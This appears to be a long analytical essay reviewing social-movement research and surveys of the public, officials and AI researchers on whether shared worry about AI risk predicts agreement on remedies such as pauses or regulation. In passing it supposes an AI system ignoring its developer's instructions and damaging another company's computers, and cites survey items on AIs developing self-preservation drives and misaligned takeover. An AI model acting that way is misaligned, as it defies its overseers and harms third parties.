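Benford and Snow cautiously claim that naming a cause limits the "reasonable" solutions. They call the match between diagnosis and remedy an empirical question and say only that "some research" supports it. They cite three studies: Benford's earlier work on the disarmament movement, a study of two West German protest campaigns, and a study of the American movement for peace in Central America. All three deal with protest in the 1980s, which is a narrow base for a claim about movements in general.

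A shared diagnosis could help predict which remedies people prefer and still leave much disagreement. Suppose a movement could pursue any of ten remedies, its diagnosis rules out seven, and its members divide evenly among the other three. Knowing the diagnosis raises the chance of guessing a member's preferred remedy from one in ten to one in three, but two members picked at random would still disagree two-thirds of the time.

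The American movement against the death penalty fits this pattern. Haines, who studied it in the 1990s, found that it had developed two wings. Abolitionists wanted to end capital punishment, while litigators concentrated on the more modest goal of saving individual clients' lives. Opposition to executions ruled out many policies, such as faster appeals, but it did not determine which strategy an opponent would pursue. The two wings kept working together, and each recognised that it needed the other.

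Feminism has a wider range of programmes. *The Role of Ideas* reproduces a classification by Ferree and Hess, who sort modern feminism by its supporters' goals and methods.

| Goal | Through personal transformation | Through social and political change |
|---|---|---|
| Free individuals | Career feminism | Liberal feminism |
| New communities | Radical feminism | Socialist feminism |

Career and liberal feminists have the same goal but disagree about the means. Because the chapter presents the four branches of feminism as different ideologies, its classification does not show whether these two groups disagree about what keeps women unequal or only about the best way to change it.

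Activists also choose remedies for reasons unrelated to their diagnosis. Benford and Snow describe Valocchi's research on the American civil rights movement, whose leaders came to emphasise rights and integration after internal battles. The result of these battles depended on who controlled important sources of funding, which organisation won favour with political elites, and which organisations those elites repressed. In China in 1989, student protesters expected the government to call them counterrevolutionaries, so they made reformist proposals and chose tactics that fitted traditional ideas of self-sacrifice and devotion to the community.

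In both cases, what activists thought was wrong with their society would explain only part of what they proposed. These cases also weaken the inference that when an organisation's diagnosis and remedy match, one led to the other. Its leaders may have written both to appeal to the same funders, officials or members of the public.

Individuals can be less coherent than organisations. Klandermans and colleagues studied farmers in the Netherlands and Spain whom activists had tried to mobilise, and found that many weren't sure whom to blame for their situation. According to Benford and Snow, the Dutch farmers in the survey blamed the European Union but were angry with their own government or with politics as a whole. A researcher who knew only whom these farmers blamed might have wrongly predicted which authority they would protest against.

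A more alarming diagnosis can also make people less confident that any remedy will work. Benford found that nuclear disarmament activists who stressed the threat's severity and urgency came to feel less able to do anything about it. They overcame this by appealing to duty, which gave people a reason to act even if they doubted they would succeed. In the formula, a higher p0 (the risk without a remedy) went with a lower s (the chance that anyone carries the remedy out). If worry about AI has the same effect, support for a remedy could rise with the risk estimate up to a point and then level off or fall. But Benford's evidence comes from people who kept campaigning, and anyone who despaired completely had probably left.

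### Weaknesses in the evidence

Benford himself criticised this research in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective* (Benford, 1997). He argued that scholars had developed many concepts and applied them to individual cases, but had rarely compared cases, movements or periods systematically. He said they had not shown that the way activists frame an issue affects whether people mobilise. In his view, researchers tended to start with a successful campaign, look back at what its activists had said, and credit the message with the success. They lacked studies of campaigns whose messages had failed.

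The same habit could exaggerate the match between diagnosis and remedy. Imagine 100 new groups, half of which propose a remedy that follows from their diagnosis. If 40 of these coherent groups and 10 of the others survive long enough for a sociologist to study them, 80% of the groups in the literature will be coherent, compared with 50% of the original groups. Readers of that literature would overestimate how often activists derive their remedies from their diagnoses, because most of the incoherent groups collapsed before anyone studied them.

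Benford also complained that the field had essentially no operational definitions, meaning rules precise enough for other researchers to test a hypothesis with. This is a serious problem for the claim that diagnosis constrains remedy, because someone who reads a group's diagnosis and remedy together can usually think of a connection between them. In a stricter test, coders would see only the diagnosis and try to pick the group's actual remedy from a list of four. If they did much better than the 25% expected by chance, that would be evidence that the diagnosis helps predict the remedy.

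He also criticised researchers for relying on interviews with leading activists, news reports and movement documents, which mostly reflect the views of leaders and other elites. He pointed to Gamson's work as a model for studying people outside these elites. Gamson organised 37 group conversations with 188 participants to learn how working-class people make sense of public controversies. A researcher could test the link between diagnosis and remedy by asking such groups what they think should be done before showing them any organisation's proposals.

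Some studies did make the comparisons that Benford wanted. Cress and Snow (2000) compared 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities and found six combinations of conditions that led to success. Well-developed diagnostic or prognostic frames appeared in more of these combinations than any other condition, and no other condition appeared in more than three. According to *The Role of Ideas*, an organisation with well-developed frames might identify shelter conditions as the problem and call on service providers to correct them, instead of blaming "the government" for "homelessness". The finding supports the idea that a specific diagnosis and a specific remedy help a group to succeed, but it does not establish that one leads to the other, because it treats the two kinds of frame together.

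*Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction* (Marullo, Pagnucco and Smith, 1996) compares surveys of US peace organisations from 1988 and 1992. As the Cold War ended, the organisations moved away from bilateral ideas, such as the nuclear weapons freeze, towards multilateral action and global interdependence. One explanation is that a new diagnosis of the threats to peace led them to new remedies. Another is that a freeze between the superpowers made little sense once the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, whatever a group thought had caused the arms race. The movement was also shrinking, so part of the change may have come from differences between the organisations that survived and those that closed.

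### Diagnosis and remedy in individual messages

Researchers can use social media to study what ordinary people write as well as what organisations say. In *Framing Social Movements on Social Media*, Mendelsohn, Vijan and colleagues (2024) analysed Twitter messages from 2018 and 2019 about guns, immigration and LGBTQ rights. They wrote a codebook, labelled some messages by hand, and built computer models to detect diagnoses, remedies and calls to action.

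Mendelsohn and colleagues found that social movement organisations focused much more on remedies and calls to action than journalists and ordinary citizens did, and that replies contained more diagnosis than original posts. The first result is another reason not to treat an organisation's platform as a description of its supporters' opinions. Someone who often posts about a problem may have no particular solution in mind, or may have one and not mention it. A survey can distinguish these cases.

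The three categories record which tasks a message performs, not whether a given diagnosis goes with a given remedy. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, gun control groups blamed easy access to guns, while gun rights groups emphasised failures by law enforcement. One person might write "Guns are too easy to buy, so ban assault rifles" and another "The police failed, so put armed guards in schools". Both messages contain a diagnosis and a remedy, but the writers want very different laws.

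A count of messages that both name a problem and propose a solution would need a benchmark. If 40% of messages named a problem and 25% proposed a solution, 10% would do both by chance. If 20% did both, that would show that people who name a problem are unusually likely to propose some solution in the same message. To learn whether people who name the same problem propose the same solution, a researcher would have to record which problem and which solution each message contains.

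### What carries over to AI

Nuclear war, like an AI catastrophe, was a forecast, but the weapons already existed and governments could count them. Disarmament activists agreed about the weapons but disagreed about why the world had them. People who worry about AI are likely to have disputes over blame like those in Austin. They can also disagree about how the danger would arise, because many of the AI systems that people fear most do not exist yet.

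New evidence might not settle these disagreements. Benford and Snow argue that a movement's claims gain credibility when an audience can read events as evidence for them, whether or not the claims are true. Suppose an AI system ignores its developer's instructions and damages another company's computers. One person may take this as evidence that nobody knows how to control such systems, and call for a pause. Another may blame the developer's carelessness and call for liability rules. Both could become more worried without coming any closer to agreeing on a remedy.

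The politics of the remedies differ more. A nuclear freeze depended mainly on two governments restraining their own weapons programmes. A pause on AI would require governments to restrain private companies, and probably to reach an agreement with rival states that have companies of their own. The history of the freeze is therefore little help in judging how likely a pause is or what its downsides would be, and the previous section showed that those two judgements can determine which remedy a person prefers.

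The disarmament movement's best-known insiders had mostly left the defence establishment. Peace groups invited former members such as Daniel Ellsberg to speak at rallies because their background made the movement's claims more credible. People who fear AI, by contrast, can also work on a technical fix inside the companies that build it. A safety researcher at one of these companies may be as worried as the campaigners and still think that the campaigners' proposal would make things worse.

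Studies of movements measure that kind of disagreement poorly because people on one side of it do not join the movement. Someone who feared nuclear war and believed that a strong arsenal prevented it had no reason to attend a disarmament meeting in Austin. Benford's study could record disputes among supporters of disarmament, but not their larger disagreement with equally frightened supporters of deterrence.

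## Surveys and experiments with the public

A survey of the general public includes people whom no movement would recruit, such as those who fear AI but want companies to build it quickly. It also includes people who think the danger is small, so range restriction is much less of a problem than in surveys of activists.

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey covered American adults' views on both the danger of AI and the response to it. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed the answers of 1,099 people whom survey firms had recruited to match the census on age, education, race, gender, income and region. The answers date from May to July 2023, so the levels of worry and support are out of date, but the links between the answers are more likely to have lasted.

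### Worry and support for restrictions

Bullock and colleagues built an index of perceived risk by averaging respondents' agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements. One was that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The other three were that robots or AIs may harm the respondent personally, people in the USA, and future generations.

They built two indexes of support for remedies in the same way. The slowdown index combines support for public campaigns to slow AI development, support for government regulation that slows it, and opposition to such regulation, scored in reverse. The ban index combines support for bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on developing sentience in robots or AIs.

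Perceived risk correlated with support for slowing AI (0.60) and with support for bans (0.64). These are strong correlations for survey research, accounting for 36% and 41% of the variance. Support for a slowdown also correlated with support for bans at 0.64, so perceived risk predicted support for bans as well as support for a slowdown did.

The chance that two worried people agree on a slowdown is still modest. Suppose both sets of answers follow a bell curve, and we split the population in half by worry and again by support for a slowdown. With a correlation of 0.60, about 70% of the more worried half would also be in the more supportive half. Two random people from the more worried half would be in the same half on support 58% of the time, compared with 50% for two random people from the whole population.

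Bullock and colleagues then used regression to compare people alike in age, gender, income, education, race, politics and how often they came across AI. Those characteristics alone explained 8% of the variance in support for a slowdown and 6% for bans. The table below shows the results after adding trust and then perceived risk. Except in the last row, each figure is the change in support, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation increase in the item on the left.

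| | Slowdown, before adding risk | Slowdown, full model | Bans, before adding risk | Bans, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | 0.49 | | 0.59 |
| Variance explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

Perceived risk is the strongest predictor of support for both remedies. People who trust companies and AI systems more tend to support restrictions less, but this link is much weaker among people who see the same risk. One explanation is that trusting the companies makes people worry less and so want fewer restrictions. A survey taken at one time cannot rule out the reverse, that worry about AI makes people distrust the companies.

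The positive effect of trust in government in the table appears only when we compare people who have the same level of trust in AI companies and AI systems. On its own, the government trust index had almost no correlation with support for either remedy (−0.05 for a slowdown and −0.01 for bans). People who trust government also tend to trust AI companies and AI systems, and people with more trust in those tend to support restrictions less.

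Two of the three questions in that index ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When Bullock and colleagues used only the plain question about trust, the effect in the full model shrank to 0.08 for both remedies. Belief that a government can restrain AI may therefore matter more than general trust in government. In the formula for comparing remedies, that belief corresponds to *s*, the chance that anyone carries the remedy out.

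### What the correlations leave out

The risk index is a poor measure of fear of catastrophe. The average answer on extinction was 3.86, slightly below the neutral point of 4, while the average on harm to future generations was 5.07. Many people with high scores may have been thinking of lost jobs, fraud or surveillance. The ban index has a similar problem, because someone could oppose sentient robots out of concern for the robots.

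Respondents also answered everything in one sitting, and a habit of agreeing with statements would raise scores for both worry and support. The slowdown questions allow a rough check for this habit. One statement supports government regulation that slows AI and another opposes it, so a consistent respondent's two answers should add up to 8. The answers averaged 4.90 and 3.40, a total of 8.30. The excess is small, but the risk and ban indexes contain no reversed statements to cancel it out. Bullock and colleagues ran a standard check and found that a single factor accounted for 37% of the variance in all the answers, below the usual warning level of 50%, though they acknowledge that this is not conclusive.

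The largest gap is in how people choose between remedies. People rated each restriction separately, and the analysis includes no question about safety research, audits or licences. Ana, who wants a pause, and Ben, who wants faster safety research, would score differently on these indexes only if Ben also opposed a slowdown. The correlations show that worried people want more restriction than unworried people do, but not what they would give up to get it.

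A more recent survey found a weaker and less regular link. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked whether AI presents an opportunity or a risk to human society, and whether it requires regulation. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28 on a seven-point scale.

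With other characteristics held equal, people who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity. People in the middle of the risk scale scored 0.21 points lower than those who saw an opportunity. Some people in this middle group may have chosen the midpoint of one question after another. People with a definite opinion about AI, even a favourable one, may also have thought more about why it needs rules. A single correlation would describe the relationship badly because support does not rise steadily with perceived risk.

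People who think AI is dangerous may still oppose a new law if they believe existing rules are good enough. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analysed survey answers with a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which answers depend on which others. Respondents' views on whether EU regulation was adequate were among the strongest predictors of support for legal requirements on AI. Support was more closely tied to ideology and emotion among people who saw AI as a risk, and to assessments of the policy's content among those who saw it as an opportunity.

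### Choosing who makes the rules

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in up to three features:

- whether the purpose was to protect people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen innovation
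- whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules
- whether the rules would apply at the national or international level

Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both. The ratings showed little disagreement, since even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint. But aiming at safety instead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, from about 44% to 56%. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were each about a quarter as large.

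These effects are causal, because the researchers assigned each proposal's features at random, but they are fairly small. Appearing first on the screen raised a proposal's chance of winning almost as much as aiming at safety did, which suggests that many respondents did not hold strong views. The researchers balanced the order of the proposals, so the advantage of appearing first does not distort their estimates.

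People who saw AI as a risk preferred safety over innovation by a substantially wider margin than people who saw it as an opportunity, as Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted before collecting the data. They had made no such prediction about the other two choices. Their supplement reports that preferences between government and firms, and between national and international rules, were "less affected" by perceived risk.

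Other beliefs predicted those two choices better. People who favoured international cooperation even if it meant giving up some national sovereignty clearly preferred international rules for AI, while those who put sovereignty first had essentially no preference. Respondents who trusted their government more were more likely to favour government rules, and those who trusted technology firms more were less likely to. Left-right ideology made little difference to any of the choices.

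Social position made a larger difference. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people with a high income, high education and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The effect of a safety objective was 8.5 percentage points smaller in the first group, and the effect of government authority was 8.6 points larger. The comparison was exploratory and was not designed to separate differences in perceived risk from differences in experience or interests.

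In this experiment, people's views of the danger helped predict which goal they preferred, but were less predictive of their preferred actor and level of government. Even the link between seeing AI as a risk and preferring safety is partly built into the questions, because preferring rules against AI harms adds little to saying that AI is a risk to society. The proposals didn't specify a policy instrument or timing, so "strengthening people's safety" could mean an audit or a ban. The proposals were randomised but people's worries were not, so the difference between worried and unworried people is only a correlation. The experiment provides little evidence about how people who fear extinction would choose between a pause and a licensing law.

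Nationality also affected the choices. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. This is awkward for campaigners who want an international pause, because the United States and China are the two countries such an agreement would most need. Chinese, German, British and American respondents preferred that governments develop the rules, but Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms.

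### Shared worries and party differences

American local officials are a clearer case of people who share a diagnosis but disagree about remedies. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to most questions about what AI would do between 2025 and 2050. Overall, majorities expected more surveillance, more misinformation and weaker data security.

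Officials' party predicted their views on remedies much better than it predicted their worries about AI. In 2023, 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans agreed that the government should regulate AI. Democrats were also more favourable to most specific measures, including rules to make AI systems safe and fair, stronger antitrust law and stricter requirements for AI in court decisions.

The officials supported some remedies for job losses far more than others. Of those surveyed, 48% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their community, and 17% expected it to increase the number. While 76% favoured retraining for workers at risk, only 24% thought that a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) would benefit the country. Even if every supporter of a basic income expected job losses, only half of the officials who expected losses would have supported it.

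Pessimism about AI and support for regulating it grew together between the two surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and public attention to AI rose sharply. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative went from 35% to 55%, and support for government regulation went from 56% to 74%. Support rose by 25 percentage points among Republicans and by 9 among Democrats, which cut the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16.

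We would expect that pattern if growing worry made officials more willing to regulate. But different officials answered in the two years, and much else changed. For example, Republicans may have heard leaders they trust call for rules, and come to support them without changing their view of the danger. An experiment can separate these explanations by changing one belief and leaving the rest alone.

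### Experiments that change the diagnosis

Researchers can make some people more worried about AI and then check whether those people also want different remedies. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) took the first of these steps in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, with 1,500 from the UK. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none.

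The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias and misinformation, and found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms somewhat lower, but the third experiment did not reproduce this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that the result concerns individuals, and that debate about existential risk could still draw institutions' funding and attention away from present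 harms.

People can add a new worry about AI without dropping the ones they had, so they may add remedies to their list rather than replace old ones. Someone who starts to fear extinction, for example, may still want rules against biased hiring software.

Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI governance policies, support for a petition for responsible AI development, and whether people signed it. Their article analyses beliefs about AI's risks and benefits but does not discuss these results. It therefore shows that a message can change people's diagnosis, but not whether their support for remedies changes as well.

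Any effect on remedies would probably have been small. Suppose that answers on the five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, so that the headlines raised perceived risk by about 0.23 standard deviations. Suppose also that the whole association between worry and support for a slowdown in Bullock and colleagues' regression, 0.49, is causal. Support would then rise by 0.11 standard deviations, or less than a fifth of a point on their seven-point scale. An experiment would need about 1,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment had 3,000 people across four groups, so finding no detectable change in the petition results would be weak evidence against a causal link.

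Longer exposure can have a bigger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the views of an audience at Harvard University before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation about the subject. The median estimate of existential risk if AI development continued unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. This is close to an estimate of the risk without a remedy. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less.

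Agreement that AI risk should be a global priority also rose, to 96%. This was the survey's closest question to a remedy, but a supporter and an opponent of a pause could both agree with it. With only 4% disagreeing, it could hardly distinguish among members of the audience. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk on the danger, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show how they would have answered a week later.

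Experiments about jobs have measured support for specific remedies. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, gave people either news about how technology would affect routine or white-collar work, or unrelated material for comparison. They expected the news to increase support for regulating AI, especially among people who did the kind of work it described. The average response was only modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly in the predicted direction.

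One interpretation is that people change their preferred remedy in response to a new diagnosis only if they can see how the two connect. A reader who knows little about AI may accept that it threatens jobs but not know whether regulation would help. However, the experiment did not assign knowledge at random, so knowledgeable people may also differ in other ways, such as paying closer attention to the article.

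Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, found a clearer causal effect in a representative sample of the US workforce. They told some workers the probability of losing a job to automation in their occupation. This changed the levels of taxation and government handouts those workers preferred, so changing part of the diagnosis did change the remedy. But the danger was personal and familiar, and voters have argued about these remedies for generations. Someone who has just become afraid of losing control of AI may never have heard of a licensing regime, whereas workers who learn that their jobs are at risk already know what unemployment benefits are for.

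Support for remedies can also change when perceived risk does not. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran an experiment with 1,041 British adults of working age, some of whom had direct contact with generative AI. The contact did not make people feel more at risk, and it gave them a more positive view of the technology. Yet it also made them more supportive of progressive social policy and led them to place themselves further to the left.

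Haslberger and colleagues conclude that people were thinking of society as a whole and not of themselves. If so, the participants may have come to expect trouble for other workers, so the experiment does not show that views on remedies are independent of diagnoses. It shows that pollsters can ask about the wrong part of a diagnosis, since a question about personal risk would have missed whatever led these people to change their minds about policy.

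### Experiments that change the remedy

People can also doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the solution attached to it, a tendency called *solution aversion*. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested the idea in four studies, three on environmental problems and one on crime. They argued that Republicans' doubts about climate science come partly from a conflict between their values and the solutions people usually propose. Campbell explained that a solution can be more immediately threatening than the problem (Duke University, 2014).

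In one experiment, participants read about climate change and one proposed remedy, and the remedy affected whether Republicans said they agreed with the climate science. The share who agreed was 55% when the remedy was a free-market solution and 22% when it was government regulation.

Liberals could show the same tendency. In the study of crime, supporters of gun control rated violence by home intruders as more serious when the proposed solution was gun control than when it was looser gun laws. Some participants in these studies may have been expressing opposition to a policy rather than their beliefs about the facts. Opinion surveys have the same problem, since a respondent who fears a law can rate the risk as low to express opposition to it.

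An effect like this could produce the correlations in public surveys even if nobody reasoned from the danger to the remedy. Suppose 100 people like the remedy that everyone associates with a problem, and another 100 dislike it. Suppose also that 55 of those who like it and 22 of those who dislike it say the problem is serious, as in the climate experiment.

| | Like the remedy | Dislike it | Total |
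|---|---|---|---|
| Say the problem is serious | 55 | 22 | 77 |
| Say it is not | 45 | 78 | 123 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

In this population, people's fear of the problem comes from their attitude to the remedy. A pollster would find that 71% of those who call the problem serious like the remedy, compared with 37% of the others, a correlation of 0.34. She might then advise a campaigner to spend money on frightening people, but it would be better to advise finding a version of the remedy that fewer people dislike.

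A remedy can also affect how much people care about an issue. In four experiments, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025, *Solution spillover*) paired issues with liberal or conservative solutions. People cared less about issues paired with solutions they disliked and more about issues paired with solutions they liked, so liberals and conservatives came to differ over how important the issues were. The effect came partly from a belief that one party can gain only at the other's expense.

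It is less clear whether solution aversion affects views of AI risk. If the effect were strong, Republican local officials, who were less keen on regulation than Democrats, should have played down the dangers of AI, but Hatz and colleagues found that the parties' views of most dangers were similar. In Bullock and colleagues' data, political orientation had no effect on support for a slowdown, and conservatives were slightly more favourable to bans before the researchers controlled for perceived risk. The public does not seem to have seen restrictions on AI as one party's policy in 2023. Kafka and colleagues' results suggest that if one party adopted a pause as its own policy, its opponents might start to see AI risk as less important.

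Researchers could test this directly by giving everyone the same description of an AI catastrophe, randomly assigning which remedy, if any, accompanies it, and then asking them to estimate the risk. One group might read about a pause, another about safety research in companies, and a third about no remedy. If people who dislike pauses gave lower estimates in the first group than in the third, their view of the remedy would be changing their diagnosis.

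Lundgren and Tallberg asked about risk before showing any proposals, so the proposals could not have influenced those answers. But respondents who followed the news would already have known what people who warn about AI tend to ask for.

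## Surveys of AI researchers and AI safety specialists

If worried people converge on one remedy once they understand the subject, AI researchers and AI safety specialists should show that agreement. Researchers know the technology, and safety specialists have usually spent years studying what to do about it. Many members of the public have never had to consider what a pause would involve or what alignment research consists of.

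### The broad field

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. Its 2023 survey is too old to describe current opinion, but it had an unusually large sample and covered both the danger of AI and the pace of its development. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those contacted.

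Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. Of the respondents, 57.8% gave at least 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, and 38% gave it at least 10%. Grace and colleagues also asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future.

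| Preferred rate | Share |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Same as now | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

In total, 34.7% chose slower progress and 38.4% chose faster progress. Two researchers picked at random would have chosen the same answer, out of five options, 24% of the time.

Grace and colleagues report the answers on risk and on pace separately. The totals are consistent with almost any relationship between the two, as three extreme cases show. In these cases, the high-risk group is the 57.8% of respondents who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

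| | Strongest possible link | No link | Strongest reverse link |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk group wanting slower progress | 60% | 35% | 0% |
| Low-risk group wanting slower progress | 0% | 35% | 82% |
| Correlation | 0.62 | 0 | −0.85 |
| Chance that two high-risk researchers agree on whether it should be slower | 52% | 55% | 100% |

The last column is implausible, but either of the first two could be close to the truth. The rate at which two worried researchers would agree is nearly the same in both. Nearly everyone in the survey answered the question about outcomes, so the individual answers could show which column is closest.

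In 2023, at least 92% of the researchers who saw a 5% or greater chance of an extremely bad outcome did not want AI progress to be much slower. Only 4.8% of all the researchers surveyed wanted much slower progress, and even if every one of them was in this high-risk group, they would make up 8% of it.

Hopes for the technology are a better explanation for this than doubts about politics. Of the respondents, 68.3% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In the formula for comparing remedies, such people would assign a slowdown a high *c*, because it delays benefits they expect to be large. Doubts about politics are unlikely to explain it because respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the fear that a rival would race ahead,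 and the question mentioned no law that governments might fail to pass.

Many more respondents wanted more safety research than wanted slower progress, with 70% saying society should prioritise safety research more than it does. At least 35% therefore wanted more safety research without wanting slower progress. But respondents did not have to say what should get less priority. Support for technical work was less clear when Grace and colleagues described the alignment problem and asked respondents to compare it with other problems in AI. A majority called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and a majority called it harder than other problems, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today.

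AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the next edition of the survey, fielded in December 2024 and published in September 2026. About 10% of those invited responded, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts draws its sample. If risk estimates drive preferences about pace, the share of researchers who want slower progress should have risen too, although news during the 14 months between the surveys could have raised both.

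In an October 2026 poll, the news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development. If it is the same poll, roughly a tenth or more wanted a complete stop, and there is a majority for restraint only when the two answers are added together.

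### Tools and agents

Researchers who disagree about the size of the danger may have different ideas of what AI systems will be like. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about 10% of those invited. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's risk estimate. Respondents used a five-point scale to rate nine statements that Field drew from interviews with AI experts. They also said when developers should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. The options were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible.

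The answers fell into two clusters. People in the "controllable tool" cluster agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated, and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster agreed that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

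People with the tool view wanted AGI sooner. Field describes the correlation between preferred timing and views on the seriousness of the risk as one of the strongest in the data. The diagram of linked beliefs leaves out correlations below 0.25, so this one should be larger. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated it 1.8, a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations.

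This is some of the best evidence that, among people who know the technology, views on the diagnosis predict views on the remedy. It concerns how AI would become dangerous, which a probability estimate alone leaves out. But "we can always just turn off our AIs" is also a forecast of how well a remedy would work, so part of the correlation is between two views about remedies. The timing question also doesn't specify a policy or who would carry it out, so two people who both answer "eventually, but not soon" could disagree about whether to get there by treaty, by licensing or by persuading the companies.

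On a more general question, 77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which alone would suggest a consensus. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. These people could sign a warning about catastrophic risk and still think that most such warnings are exaggerated.

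Safety researchers made up only 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Their average ratings for all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. They strongly rejected the idea that we can always turn AIs off (an average rating of 1.29, against 2.93 for academics), and most wanted AGI eventually but not soon. The group is too small for these figures to show much about how safety researchers in general would divide over remedies.

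Field suggests that unfamiliarity with safety research explains some of the scepticism. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it. The gap could also arise because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about safety research.

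Field ran a reading test that could have separated these explanations, randomly assigning each person one of four passages and comparing their ratings before and after. Three were warnings about technology by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance.

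The test was too small to show that the two clusters are robust worldviews, though Field takes the result as support for that view. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is a full point on the five-point scale. Using each person's earlier answers makes the test more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect the quarter-point shift that Hoes and Gilardi produced in the public with news headlines.

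### What worried specialists would fund

The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work, surveyed attendees in February 2026 and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The middle half of the estimates ran from 14% to 50%, and nobody gave less than 5%.

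The respondents then rated whether people working on existential risk should devote more or fewer resources to various dangers, on a scale from −2 (much less) to 2 (much more). They gave the highest average rating, 0.78, to a takeover by humans using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, with 73% wanting more or much more devoted to it. A takeover by misaligned AI received an average rating of −0.14.

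That small negative number combines two groups that leaned in opposite directions. Attendees who expected even odds of AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Attendees who disagreed about when the danger would arrive, which is part of the diagnosis, also tended to have different priorities.

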